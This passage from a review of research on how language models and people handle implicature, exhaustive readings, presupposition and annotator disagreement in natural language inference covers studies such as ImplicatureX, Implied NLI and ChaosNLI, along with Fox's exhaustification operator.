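- **Probability:** after "The movie is good", is "The movie is not excellent" a more probable continuation than "The movie is excellent"?
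- **Prompting:** the model answers a question about what one can conclude from "The movie is good". In one version, it judges a single conclusion, and in the other it chooses between the two.

The two measures agreed poorly, with correlations mostly between 0.10 and 0.25. The models gave more pragmatic answers when they had to choose between two conclusions, and some Qwen2 models chose the pragmatic one almost every time.

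Those near-perfect scores are the least human-like result in the study. Cho also measured how much each model's answers varied across the 60 word pairs. The Qwen2 models' answers varied clearly when they judged one conclusion at a time, but when they chose between two, the variation was zero or almost zero in eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt.

The order of the options may be responsible. In Cho's example prompts, the pragmatic conclusion is always option 1, so a model that favoured "1" would get a perfect score with no variation. The prompts also lack an option for "neither follows", the literal answer. Cho's accuracy measure counts the pragmatic answer as correct for all 60 pairs, even though people often don't give that answer for some of them.

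*Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (2024) judges models against people's answers. About 40 people answered questions such as whether Mary, who calls a problem hard, thinks it is not unsolvable. But the researchers reduced the answers for each item to a single "yes" or "no". If 55% of people say "yes" to one item and 95% to another, a model gets full marks for answering "yes" to both.

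### Withdrawing an implicature

When a speaker cancels an implicature, a listener who has drawn it should give it up, or at least become less sure of it. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ImplicatureX, a set of 271 implicatures, each with a remark that cancels it. For example, "Some places nail them for tax" suggests that not all places do, until the speaker adds, "I think they all do that now." Linguists checked the items, and 90 people rated how likely each implied statement was, with or without the cancelling remark.

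The researchers first tested whether models recognise the implicature by asking them whether the implied statement is true or false. The best model for each type of implicature scored as follows.

| Type of implicature | Items | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" to "not all", from telephone calls | 46 | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Unstated causes in newspaper articles | 31 | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
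| Invented or adapted two-line dialogues | 144 | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
| Real telephone conversations | 50 | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score in the first row is almost no evidence of pragmatic reasoning, because Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also got every one of these items right when the researchers removed the remark containing "some". "Not all places nail them for tax" is probably true even without that remark, since few things are true of all places. A test of this inference needs statements that would be doubtful without the premise.

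The implicatures from real conversations are harder because they depend on the situation. For example, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speaker's family plays golf near home. Every model except Llama did worse than chance on these items, although with only 50 items the margin of error is about 14 points. The comparison with people is inexact because a model's answer counted as correct only if it rated the implied statement more likely true than false, while a person only had to rate it above their own average for all items.

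To pass the full test, a model had to recognise the implicature and then assign it a lower probability after the cancellation. Any fall counted, so the test is lenient. On the real conversations, the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, passed 40% of the time, and people passed 72%.

GPT-5.4 almost always kept its answer after an irrelevant remark, but updated correctly only 32% of the time after a remark that cancelled the implicature and 32% of the time after one that strengthened it. The figure for strengthening remarks may understate its ability. The researchers estimated its probabilities from ten answers per item, so if it had already answered "true" all ten times, its estimated probability of "true" couldn't rise and the item counted as a failure.

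*PILAPS* (November 2026) tests humour, irony and violations of Grice's rules of conversation in English and Chinese, and the correct answer is the speaker's intended meaning. The literal meaning was the most common wrong answer in 31 of 32 combinations of model and language. In longer dialogues, literal answers made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's. Models may choose the literal option because it often shares words with the remark, the same shortcut that misled RoBERTa on idioms.

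Dividing the reasoning into steps can help show where models have difficulty. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) wrote programs that follow a theory of pragmatics and call on a language model for individual steps. The language models were good at proposing alternatives, including other things a speaker could have said. They were worse at judging the formal quantities that the theories use, though they did better on intuitive judgements.

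### More reasoning, more literal answers

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) studied what happens to implicatures when a model reasons before answering. They tested 40 open models and seven commercial ones, changing only how much each model reasoned. In a typical item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model answers whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play". They treated both answers as permissible and recorded which one the model chose.

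In 30 of the 40 open models, reasoning significantly reduced pragmatic answers for "some", "or" or both. Four models moved the other way. The table shows the change in percentage points for seven models. In the last two columns, the models judged whether the implicature follows from the sentence, choosing among three options instead of answering "yes" or "no". This task is much closer to NLI.

| Model | "Some", yes/no | "Or", yes/no | "Some", three options | "Or", three options |
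|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28 | −36 | −34 | −14 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51 | −47 | −38 | −20 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50 | −58 | −31 | −33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −17 | −22 | −1 | −3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −31 | −25 | −1 | −1 |
| GPT-5 | −21 | −19 | −6 | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21 | +11 | −5 | −16 |

The effect of reasoning depends heavily on the format. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more pragmatic in one format and more literal in the other, and the effect on Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b nearly vanished in the format closest to NLI. A small change shows only that reasoning made little difference, since the model may already have been literal without it. DeepSeek-V4 was another exception. In the yes/no format, reasoning made DeepSeek-V4 Pro 9 points more pragmatic on "some" and DeepSeek-V4 Flash 17 points more pragmatic.

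Kou and colleagues cut off the written reasoning at various points and made the model answer immediately, to see when its answer changed. Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer for "some" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% after the full reasoning. Qwen3-32B's rate fell without first rising. In 67% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning texts for "some", the model gave the pragmatic answer at one or more early cuts and the literal answer at the end. A forced early answer isn't necessarily one the model would have settled on, so this is indirect evidence about how it reaches its final answer.

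People seem to show the opposite pattern. In some experiments, adults who rejected "Some elephants are mammals" (because all are) took longer than those who accepted it, and they rejected it less often under time pressure. Other experiments cast doubt on whether the inference takes extra time. A rival theory holds that people draw the inference by default and cancel it if the context, or a check of the literal meaning, counts against it. Kou and colleagues think their results fit this theory better. A simpler explanation is that reasoning models have been trained heavily on mathematics and logic, and treat the question as a logic problem.

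Training can make a model's answers more or less pragmatic. OLMo-3's share of pragmatic answers for "some" fell from 76% to 40% after training on examples of written reasoning, but was 78% after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Tülu-3's share fell when its developers trained it on preferences between answers. Training on reasoning doesn't always produce literal answers, though. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from another model's reasoning, gave pragmatic answers 86% of the time, compared with 41% for the model it came from.

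Reasoning generally helped with inferences that depend on context. Qwen3-8B improved by 18 points on one set of indirect answers to questions and by 11 points on figurative language. Kou and colleagues also tried taking the answer after 128 tokens as final on questions about "some" and "or". This raised Qwen3-8B's pragmatic answers on new items from 1% to 21%, so most of its answers were still literal.

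### Training a model to recognise implied meaning

*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari et al., 2025) proposes splitting entailment into two labels, explicit and implied. In one premise, Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party, and Sophie says she is too tired. "Sophie claims to be too tired" is an explicit entailment, and "Sophie would prefer not to attend the party this evening" is implied.

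The Implied NLI dataset has 10,000 premises with four hypotheses each. The researchers took examples from four existing collections about indirect answers and social norms, and had Gemini-Pro turn them into premise-hypothesis pairs. Six of the researchers then labelled a sample of 200 pairs. At least two of three annotators agreed with the dataset's label on 93.5% of these, so a "correct" answer is what most of a small group of researchers would conclude.

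Implied entailment is much broader than implicature, because it includes any inference that takes an extra step of logic, world knowledge or figurative interpretation. A good score on the dataset is therefore little evidence of how well a model handles "some" and "all".

Models trained on older datasets often missed implied entailments. A T5 model trained on MultiNLI recognised 96.5% of the explicit entailments but only 52.8% of the implied ones. One trained on ANLI did better, recognising 71.4% of the implied ones, probably because ANLI contains more of them. After training on Implied NLI, the largest T5 model labelled 92.4% of all pairs and 88.5% of the implied entailments correctly. GPT-4, given eight examples in the prompt, scored 75.3% overall and 64.5% on the implied entailments. Havaldar and colleagues say that every model did worse on implied entailments than overall, but in their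 results Claude 3 Sonnet did better on them (73.8% against 68.6%).

After the researchers merged the two entailment labels and further trained a model on the new data, having already trained it on standard NLI, its scores on four older datasets changed by at most 1.3 points. Its ANLI score rose from 72.5% to 73.4%.

The next table shows how well the training transferred to datasets it did not include. NormBank and SocialChem describe social situations, and the conversations come from two datasets of indirect answers.

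| Trained on | Accuracy on the same collections | Tested on | Accuracy on the new collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormBank | 91.7% | SocialChem | 79.5% |
| SocialChem | 91.3% | NormBank | 85.0% |
| Conversations | 96.5% | Both situation collections | 69.5% |
| Both situation collections | 91.3% | Conversations | 79.6% |
| NormBank and conversations | 94.5% | SocialChem | 80.4% |
| SocialChem and conversations | 94.2% | NormBank | 85.1% |

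Havaldar and colleagues call these results impressive, and the scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. But adding the conversations to the training data improved accuracy on a new situation collection by less than one point in both cases. Nearly all the transfer came from the other situation collection, so the models seem to have learned more about implied meaning in one kind of text than about implication in general. Gemini-Pro also wrote the hypotheses for all four collections, so some of the transfer may come from its writing style.

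### Presupposition

IMPPRES also tests presupposition, where BERT did well on some triggers and badly on others. It always accepted that "Jo's cat yawned" entails that Jo has a cat, and usually still did when the premise was a question or a negated sentence. But it almost never accepted that "Both flowers that bloomed died" entails that exactly two flowers bloomed. For conditionals, it is again unclear which label is correct. Many theories predict that "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" presupposes only that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets. The hypothesis "Theo has a wife" would then be neutral, but people generally label it an entailment. In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) gave about 8,500 such pairs both a theoretical and a human label, and found that four small models mostly agreed with the human labels. They concluded that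 the models relied on shallow patterns. The human labels are nearly all entailment, so agreeing with them is weak evidence of understanding. *Let's CONFER* (2025), an earlier test of conditionals, used a prompt about whether the hypothesis "must always be true", which favours the theorists' answer.

### Whether a literal answer is an error

Answering "neutral" when the premise has "some" and the hypothesis has "not all" is an error if entailment means what a typical reader would conclude and if typical readers conclude "not all" from "some". The error can also cause practical problems, as in Kou and colleagues' example of an assistant that reads "some of the tests failed" as leaving open that all of them did. A person who did this regularly would seem obtuse, even without making any mistake in logic.

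Literal answers can be defended on the grounds that a speaker who says "some" hasn't asserted "not all" and can still take back that suggestion. For example, a program that checks summaries against their sources shouldn't accept "The minister said that not all the hostages were free" if she said only that some were free. Jeretič and colleagues regard both the literal and the pragmatic labels as rational. A literal answer is also the natural one if the instructions ask what is "definitely" true, as those for SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI do.

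Some prompts make the literal reading of "some" correct by asking for logic. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) told seven open models to act as a "strict logician" and gave them premises such as one stating that every heart on a card was red. The gold label for the hypothesis "Some of the hearts were red" is "true", the literal answer. A pragmatic answer would be an error under that instruction, so a model's score on these items doesn't show how it would read "some" in a conversation.

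The two sides could agree on more labels if datasets marked implied conclusions separately, as Implied NLI does. "Some students passed" would then imply "Not all students passed" without explicitly entailing it. But Implied NLI has no label for implied contradiction. A reader who takes "some" to mean "not all" will reject the hypothesis "All students passed", and must still label it either "contradiction", which treats the implicature as fact, or "neutral", which ignores it.

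## Exhaustification and the assumption that a list is complete

"Some students passed" suggests that not all did, because the speaker could have said "all". Listeners draw similar conclusions about things a speaker doesn't mention. If someone asks which of Gloria, Adam, Fred and Sue attended a show and the answer is "Adam did", the listener usually concludes that the other three did not. Linguists call this an exhaustive reading of the answer.

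### A silent "only"

In 2007 the linguist Danny Fox defined an operator that turns a statement into its exhaustive reading, much like an unpronounced "only". Chierchia, Fox and Spector developed this approach in 2012, and *Free choice, simplification, and Innocent Inclusion* (Bar-Lev and Fox, 2020) sets out the definition. The operator takes a statement and a set of alternatives, keeps the statement, and denies some of the alternatives, but it is difficult to decide which ones to deny.

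The simplest rule is to deny every alternative that the statement doesn't already entail. This works for "Adam attended", because the statement stays true if Gloria, Fred and Sue all stayed at home. It fails for "Mary ate ice cream or cake", whose alternatives are "Mary ate ice cream" (A), "Mary ate cake" (B), and "A and B". The rule would deny all three, but denying both A and B makes "A or B" false. Denying A but not B would avoid the contradiction, but there is no more reason to deny A than to deny B.

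Fox's procedure avoids both problems:

1. Find every maximal set of alternatives that one can deny together while the statement stays true. A set is maximal if denying any further alternative would cause a contradiction.
2. Deny only the alternatives that belong to all of these sets.

For "A or B", one maximal set contains A and "A and B", which leaves Mary with only the cake. The other contains B and "A and B", which leaves her with only the ice cream. Only "A and B" is in both sets, so the result is "A or B, and not both", which is how people usually read the sentence.

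In symbols, let *S* be the statement and *C* its alternatives. *IE*, the set of alternatives to deny, is the intersection of all maximal subsets *C*′ of *C* for which *S* and the denials of everything in *C*′ are consistent:

Exh(*S*) = *S* ∧ ¬*q* for every *q* in *IE*

The operator can also add a positive conclusion. "Mary is allowed to eat ice cream or cake" suggests that she may choose either, although in standard logic it means only that she is allowed at least one. The procedure denies that she is allowed to eat both together. Fox then applies the operator again, with alternatives that are already exhaustive, such as "Mary is allowed ice cream and not cake" and "Mary is allowed cake and not ice cream". Both of these alternatives can be denied without contradiction. Since Mary is allowed at least one of the foods, and it is false that she is allowed just one, she is allowed each. Bar-Lev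 and Fox get the same result in a single step, with an operator that also asserts some alternatives after denying others. In NLI, the hypothesis "Mary is allowed to eat cake" is therefore an entailment for most readers but neutral in standard logic.

The result of exhaustification depends on which alternatives are in the set. Suppose the statement is "Mary came" and it also matters whether Peter came. If "Mary and Peter came" is an alternative, denying it gives "only Mary came". But if "Mary came and Peter didn't" were also an alternative, the operator could deny neither, because one of them must be true whenever Mary came. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. The traditional solution is to include "Mary and Peter came" as an alternative and leave out "Mary came and Peter didn't" (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022, *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*).

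### Grammar or conversation

On the rival view, listeners work out "not both" through the general conversational reasoning Grice described, without a silent operator. They reason that a cooperative speaker who knew that Mary ate both foods would have said "and". Both views need alternatives, but only the conversational one requires the speaker to be forthcoming.

Fox (2014), in *Cancelling the Maxim of Quantity*, therefore imagines a speaker who openly withholds information. In a television game, five of 100 boxes contain a million dollars each. The host knows which ones, and everyone understands that her hints are incomplete. She says, "There is money in box 20 or 25." In ordinary conversation, this would suggest both that she doesn't know which of the two boxes has the money and that they don't both have it. In the game, it no longer suggests that she doesn't know. If "not both" also depended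 on the host giving all the relevant information, it should disappear too.

Fox thinks the "not both" reading can survive. If both boxes turned out to contain money, a contestant could sensibly complain that the hint was wrong. The same complaint would make no sense if the host had said "box 20 or 25 or both". This is one linguist's judgement about an imagined conversation. Fox also treats the operator as optional, so his theory predicts only that listeners can read the hint as "not both", and they may often not do so. The dispute covers much more than this case. Van Tiel's *Approaches to scalar inferences* surveys five topics, including implicatures inside larger sentences.

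The choice of theory affects what a label means. If the operator is part of grammar, the exhaustive reading is one of the sentence's literal meanings, and a strict annotator could use it to label a pair a contradiction. If the inference is conversational, it is a well-founded guess about what the writer meant.

### When readers expect more than the text mentions

Background knowledge can work against an exhaustive reading. If Mary and Peter nearly always go out together, "Mary came" might lead a listener to expect that Peter came too. Cremers and colleagues tested how people combine background knowledge with exhaustive readings.

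Participants read about Alex, who is choosing between a sandwich alone and a lunch deal of a sandwich and soup. The researchers varied the price of the deal from $12, which made the soup free, to $19, which saved only a dollar. Participants first rated on a slider how likely Alex was to order the soup if she ordered the sandwich. One group then learned that Alex, when asked what she had ordered, answered "The sandwich", and rated on a second slider how likely she was to have ordered the soup. Another group learned what Alex had ordered and wrote the answer they thought she would give. After an attention check, 222 people remained in the first group and 224 in the second.

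The experiment also tested the Rational Speech Act framework, which turns Gricean reasoning into probabilities. Its basic version has three steps:

1. A literal listener rules out the situations in which a message is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest.
2. A speaker prefers messages that make this listener confident of the truth, but avoids costly ones. The chance of choosing a message is proportional to e^(λ*U*), where *U* is the logarithm of the literal listener's probability for the true situation, minus the message's cost, and λ measures how consistently the speaker picks the best message.
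3. A more sophisticated listener uses Bayes' rule to work out which situation would have led the speaker to choose that message.

This model can predict the opposite of an exhaustive reading. Suppose that the soup has a prior probability of 0.9, that λ is 1, and that "the sandwich and the soup" and "only the sandwich" each cost 0.5 more than "the sandwich". If Alex ordered both, she says "the sandwich" with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.61), or 0.60. If she ordered only the sandwich, the short answer would mislead the literal listener, so she uses it with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.61), or 0.14. The probability of soup after hearing "the sandwich" is then:

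(0.9 × 0.60) / (0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.14) = 0.97

Only 15 of 147 responses put the soup's probability above the earlier estimate, although the model predicts that an answer that leaves out the soup would make it more likely. These responses were less common when the first estimate was high, which is what one would expect from random errors but contrary to the model. The exhaustive reading did get weaker when people expected the soup. Each extra 10 points on the first slider went with about 5 extra points on the second.

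All 72 writers who were told that Alex had ordered both the sandwich and the soup mentioned both. Readers who knew this would have put the probability that she had also ordered soup near zero after reading "the sandwich", whatever they had expected before, but many left it well above zero. When Alex had ordered only the sandwich, writers who had expected her to buy the soup were somewhat more likely to say so explicitly, for example with "just the sandwich".

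Cremers and colleagues compared nine models using AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The basic model scored worst, at 659. Two models tied at 492. In one, grammar can give a message an exhaustive meaning, and in the other, the listener suspects that the speaker has unusual expectations. Both fits relied on implausible message costs. The answers "the sandwich and the soup" and "only the sandwich" were equally long on average, about 36 characters, so the researchers then required their costs to be equal. With that constraint, the grammatical model scored 514, the suspicious-listener model 591 and the basic model 674.

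This favours a grammatical mechanism, though the researchers added the equal-cost requirement after seeing the first results, and the experiment used only one lunch scenario. The effect of expectations may also depend on the material. One earlier study they cite found that prior beliefs hardly affected exhaustive readings, and another, on "some" and "all", found an effect about an eighth as large.

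### Two ANLI pairs under one tag

The ANLI tag for exhaustification covers more than the exhaustification operator does. Williams and colleagues describe it as a combination of three categories from an older scheme by LoBue and Yates, called "mutual exclusivity", "functionality" and "omniscience". Roughly, mutual exclusivity means that two things can't both be true, and functionality means that a relation allows only one answer, as with a person's place of birth. Omniscience, the only one of the three that is an assumption about the text, means roughly that the text mentions everything relevant.

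The hypothesis in the linguistics pair calls form and meaning "the only aspects" of the subject. This contradicts the premise, which also lists context, whether or not the premise's list is complete. The labels of other hypotheses about the same premise would depend on whether the list is complete. Only the hypothesis in the top row of the table below comes from ANLI.

| Hypothesis | Label if the list may be incomplete | Label if the list is complete |
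|---|---|---|
| Form and meaning are the only aspects | contradiction | contradiction |
| Form, meaning and context are the only aspects | neutral | entailment |
| Linguistics also analyses how languages change | neutral | contradiction |

Williams and colleagues define the tag with an example like the middle row, where a field that involves X, Y and Z has no other aspects. A model could therefore get the linguistics pair right without the ability the definition describes.

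The other pair, in which the rapper Two Chainz is said to have written a novel by William Faulkner, is closer to the definition. The alternatives to the premise are statements that other people wrote the novel. They can all be denied together, so the operator does so, which has the same effect as assuming that the text names every author.

But a reader can also reach the label without assuming that the premise lists every author. The novel came out in 1929 and the rapper was born in 1977, so he couldn't have written it. The hypothesis can also have an exhaustive reading, in which Two Chainz wrote the novel alone, and that contradicts the premise even if its list of authors is incomplete. The phrase "actually wrote" encourages this reading because "actually" suggests that he wrote it instead of someone else. So a correct answer wouldn't show that a model had treated the list as complete, and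 a wrong one could come from a lack of information about Two Chainz.

The tag's boundaries are also uncertain. In one pair, the premise is that the Argentine footballer Raúl Alberto Osella, born in 1984, played for his country's under-17 team in 2001, and the hypothesis is that he no longer plays for that team. This pair has the exhaustification tag, although his age is enough to show that the hypothesis is true. In another pair, the premise is that someone called Singh won "the award" for women's leadership in industry, and the hypothesis is that Singh won many such awards. The gold label is contradiction, which seems to require assuming that the text would have mentioned other awards, but the pair has only the pragmatic tag.

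### What a model has to supply

Negation appears in the text as a word or prefix, but sentences often don't show whether a list is complete. English can mark a complete list with "only" and a partial one with "including" or "among others", but most sentences use neither. For example, the phrase "the novel by William Faulkner" is the same whether or not he had a co-author. A model that learns mainly from the words in the text has little evidence for deciding such cases.

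The alternatives are also missing from the premise. For "some", the alternative "all" is part of the language and is the same in most sentences. The alternatives to "Adam" in "Adam attended" are particular people, who vary with the situation. In NLI, the hypothesis often names an alternative, as with Two Chainz, but the model still has to recognise that this person is an alternative to Faulkner in the same role. Someone who illustrated the book or wrote its introduction would not be one.

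Whether to read a list as complete also depends on what question the text answers. If the question is "Did Mary come to the party?", the answer "She did" gives no reason to think that Peter stayed at home. If the question is "Which of Mary, Peter and Sue came?", the answer "Mary did" suggests that Peter and Sue didn't. ANLI premises seldom come with a question, so the reader has to guess one from the kind of text. The opening of an encyclopedia article about a novel normally names all its authors, while a news story about a protest may quote only two of the thousands of people who were there.

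Many premises are excerpts, such as those in ANLI's first two rounds, which contain at most 600 characters of a Wikipedia article. Even if the article lists all of Singh's awards, the excerpt may include only one. Readers can expect a cooperative writer to mention everything relevant in a published text, but this expectation is much weaker for a passage that somebody else cut out.

### Markers of completeness in Korean

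Korean can mark exhaustive readings on the noun itself, so researchers can test whether models respond to an explicit cue. *Do language models capture implied discourse meanings?* (Shin and Trott, 2024) compares two endings on the object of a sentence. In answer to "What did Mina bring?", "pizza" with the ending *nun* implies that she brought nothing else, and the speaker can't comfortably add that she also brought a cake. The ending *lul*, which normally marks the object of a verb, can carry the same implication, but the speaker can take it back. With no ending, "pizza" has no exhaustive implication.

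The test used 48 short dialogues with the same structure. In one, a person asks what Yuna received at an event that awarded medals and trophies. The reply says she received a medal, with either *lul* or *nun* attached to "medal", and a second sentence adds either that she also received a trophy or that she didn't. Shin and Trott measured the probability that each of six models, ranging from one with 125 million parameters to GPT-3, assigned to the second sentence. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 34 native speakers instead rated how appropriate the second sentence was, from 1 to 7.

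After *nun*, the native speakers rated continuations like "also received a trophy" clearly lower than ones like "didn't receive a trophy". After *lul*, they rated the two about equally. None of the models matched this pattern. GPT-3 assigned "also received" a lower probability than "didn't receive" after *nun*, in line with the speakers' ratings, but a higher probability after *lul*. GPT-4 rated "also received" lower after both endings, and the gap was no larger for *nun*. GPT-3's preference after *lul* may not be an error, since a more likely continuation isn't necessarily more appropriate.

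The researchers then reversed the task. They stated what the speaker wanted to convey, for example that Yuna received only the medal (an exhaustive message) or that she received both prizes, and tested which form of the answer the models preferred. Of the six models measured by probability, only Polyglot-Ko, a mainly Korean model with 12.8 billion parameters, gave *nun* a higher probability when the message was exhaustive. GPT-4 had to choose between an answer with an ending and one without, and it often changed its choice when the options swapped places. When the message was exhaustive, it tended to leave the ending off, while most of the 35 native speakers in this task included it.

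All the models had more trouble with the ending that also has an ordinary grammatical function. Shin and Trott suggest that an implied meaning is harder to learn for a form that usually has none. An English noun phrase such as "a medal" is a more extreme case, because it looks the same with and without the exhaustive reading. However, the tasks didn't require NLI labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about the ANLI pairs. They are also weak evidence about current models, because the models tested date from 2023 or earlier.

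## How far people agree on the correct label

Readers can disagree about whether a list is complete, and about many other judgements that NLI requires. In SNLI and MultiNLI, a gold label needs the agreement of only three of five annotators, so two may have chosen a different label. A model marked wrong on such a pair may have given a defensible answer. Researchers have collected many more labels per pair to find out how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from real differences in interpretation.

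### Disagreement that more labels do not remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 short pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. Fifty people rated each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each pair would scatter around a single value. The researchers fitted each pair's ratings with one bell curve and then with a mixture that could use several, and tested both on ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs. For about 20% of pairs, a second curve had substantial weight, and the extra curves usually predicted the held-back ratings better. New raters therefore split in the same way as earlier ones, so collecting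 more ratings measures the split but doesn't remove it. For one pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something is always forceful.

Raters disagreed more when they had more context, so missing context didn't explain the disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, most people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group ruled out picnicking and a smaller group still left it open. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could account for some of the increase. Even so, ANLI's paragraph-length premises don't guarantee that people will agree on the labels.

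### One hundred labels per pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the usual three labels and collected 100 annotations for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs. They chose pairs on which exactly three of the original five annotators had agreed, about 15% of each development set, so the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, contains far more disagreement than SNLI or MultiNLI as a whole. Workers first had to label five easy pairs correctly, and about 40% failed. The researchers also mixed in pairs with near-unanimous answers and blocked workers who got too many of them wrong.

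The majority of the 100 new labels differed from the gold label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The gold label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral. In other cases, the new labels confirmed that people were divided. For example, half of the workers accepted that a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", and the other half chose neutral.

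The researchers then compared the spread of human answers with the probabilities that nine fine-tuned encoders gave to the labels. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two match. If *p* is the human spread, *q* is the model's and *m* is their average, then:

distance = √(½ KL(*p*, *m*) + ½ KL(*q*, *m*)), where KL(*p*, *m*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*)

The measure penalises certainty heavily when people are divided. For the parachute pair, a model certain of entailment would have a distance of 0.46. A model that split its probability evenly across the three labels would do better, at 0.36, even though it would give a third of the probability to contradiction, which nobody chose.

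| Average distance from the human spread | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Even split across the labels | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| Best of the nine models | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| A second group of people | 0.061 | 0.070 |

On the MultiNLI pairs, no model predicted the spread of human labels better than an even split across the labels would. The second group of people, who labelled 200 pairs from each source, produced a spread very close to the first group's, so the result is reproducible. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that BERT's probabilities matched the human spread poorly, even on pairs where its top label was the majority's. These encoders were trained on single labels, which did little to reward learning the spread. Newer work still uses *ChaosNLI*, for instance *SHALA-LLM* (2026), which deals with ambiguous labels in aligning language models. According to *EVADE* (2025), language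 models given the human labels can write explanations that help to approximate the spread about as well as human-written ones do.

Models also looked closer to human accuracy under the old labels than under the new ones. On the MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa-Large matched 67% of the old gold labels, and the majority labels from the second group of people matched 66%. Against the new majority labels, the model scored 64% and people scored 86%.

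Model accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs people agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least. Nie, Zhou and Bansal concluded that most of models' remaining errors on SNLI and MultiNLI were on disputed pairs, and questioned whether improving on those pairs was useful. That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to ANLI, because its writers were looking for any weakness in a model and its pairs had to pass a check by other workers.

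### Why people choose different labels

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorts 450 ChaosNLI pairs and 60 other disputed MultiNLI pairs by ten possible reasons for disagreement. Some concern the meaning of the sentences, others gaps in the instructions, and two the annotators' habits.

The most common reason for disagreement was that an inference was likely but not certain. When Sir James nods after someone calls a situation absurd, 63 of 100 people accept that he finds it absurd and 35 choose neutral. The second most common reason was word meaning. One premise describes a place that squeezed in about 40,000 people but is "not large enough", and annotators disagreed about whether it "doesn't hold many people".

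People also tended to choose entailment when the two sentences shared most of their words. The same shortcut caused RoBERTa's errors on negation and idioms, so models may have learned some of it from the labels.

When people are split between two labels, one of them is usually neutral. Of 604 ChaosNLI pairs where no label got 60 votes, 291 were split between entailment and neutral, 205 between neutral and contradiction, and only 32 between entailment and contradiction. The other 76 had substantial support for all three labels. A model's answer may therefore be defensible when it is "neutral" and the gold label is something else, but confusing entailment with contradiction rarely is.

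### Telling errors from legitimate variation

A minority label may reflect another reasonable reading or a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by asking annotators to check their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 of the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it rejected every explanation they had written for it.

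In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit. A third chose entailment and a fourth chose contradiction, but both later rejected their own explanations. Two colleagues still accepted the explanation for contradiction, so annotators can disagree with others about whether their own explanations are valid.

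The researchers report that in 37.6% of the pairs, an annotator found an error in their own work. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after these self-checks, and to 0.69 when they kept only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted. Even then, the pairs had an average of 1.28 valid labels each, so removing the errors didn't leave one correct label for every pair.

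Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data and found that disagreement followed patterns. Some annotators were consistently stricter than others, and some pairs tended to accept each other's reasoning. The odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, but the researchers used the annotations to identify those items, which explains part of the difference. Annotators were also less likely to retract their labels on ambiguous items, as we would expect if they still found their chosen reading sensible. Four annotators are too few to show how common such differences are among annotators generally.

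Newer work tries to make these distinctions at lower cost. *EVADE* uses language models to find wrong labels by writing and checking the explanations. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that systems should detect ambiguity and that researchers should ask why interpretations differ.

### Doubtful labels in ANLI

Williams and colleagues report that the main expert who tagged ANLI's 3,200 development pairs disagreed with the gold label on 2.6% of them and thought that several labels were possible for 5.0%. The share with several possible labels rose from 2.8% in round one to 7.6% in round three.

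In one pair, the premise is that the judge Albert Levitt died in June 1968, and the hypothesis is that his life ended in the summer of 1978. The target model correctly predicted contradiction, but the gold label is neutral, so the dataset records the pair as a model error.

Other labels have gone out of date. A worker wrote that *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old", because the premise mentions a 1978 film and its 2004 remake. That was true in 2019, but a model that uses today's date should reject it.

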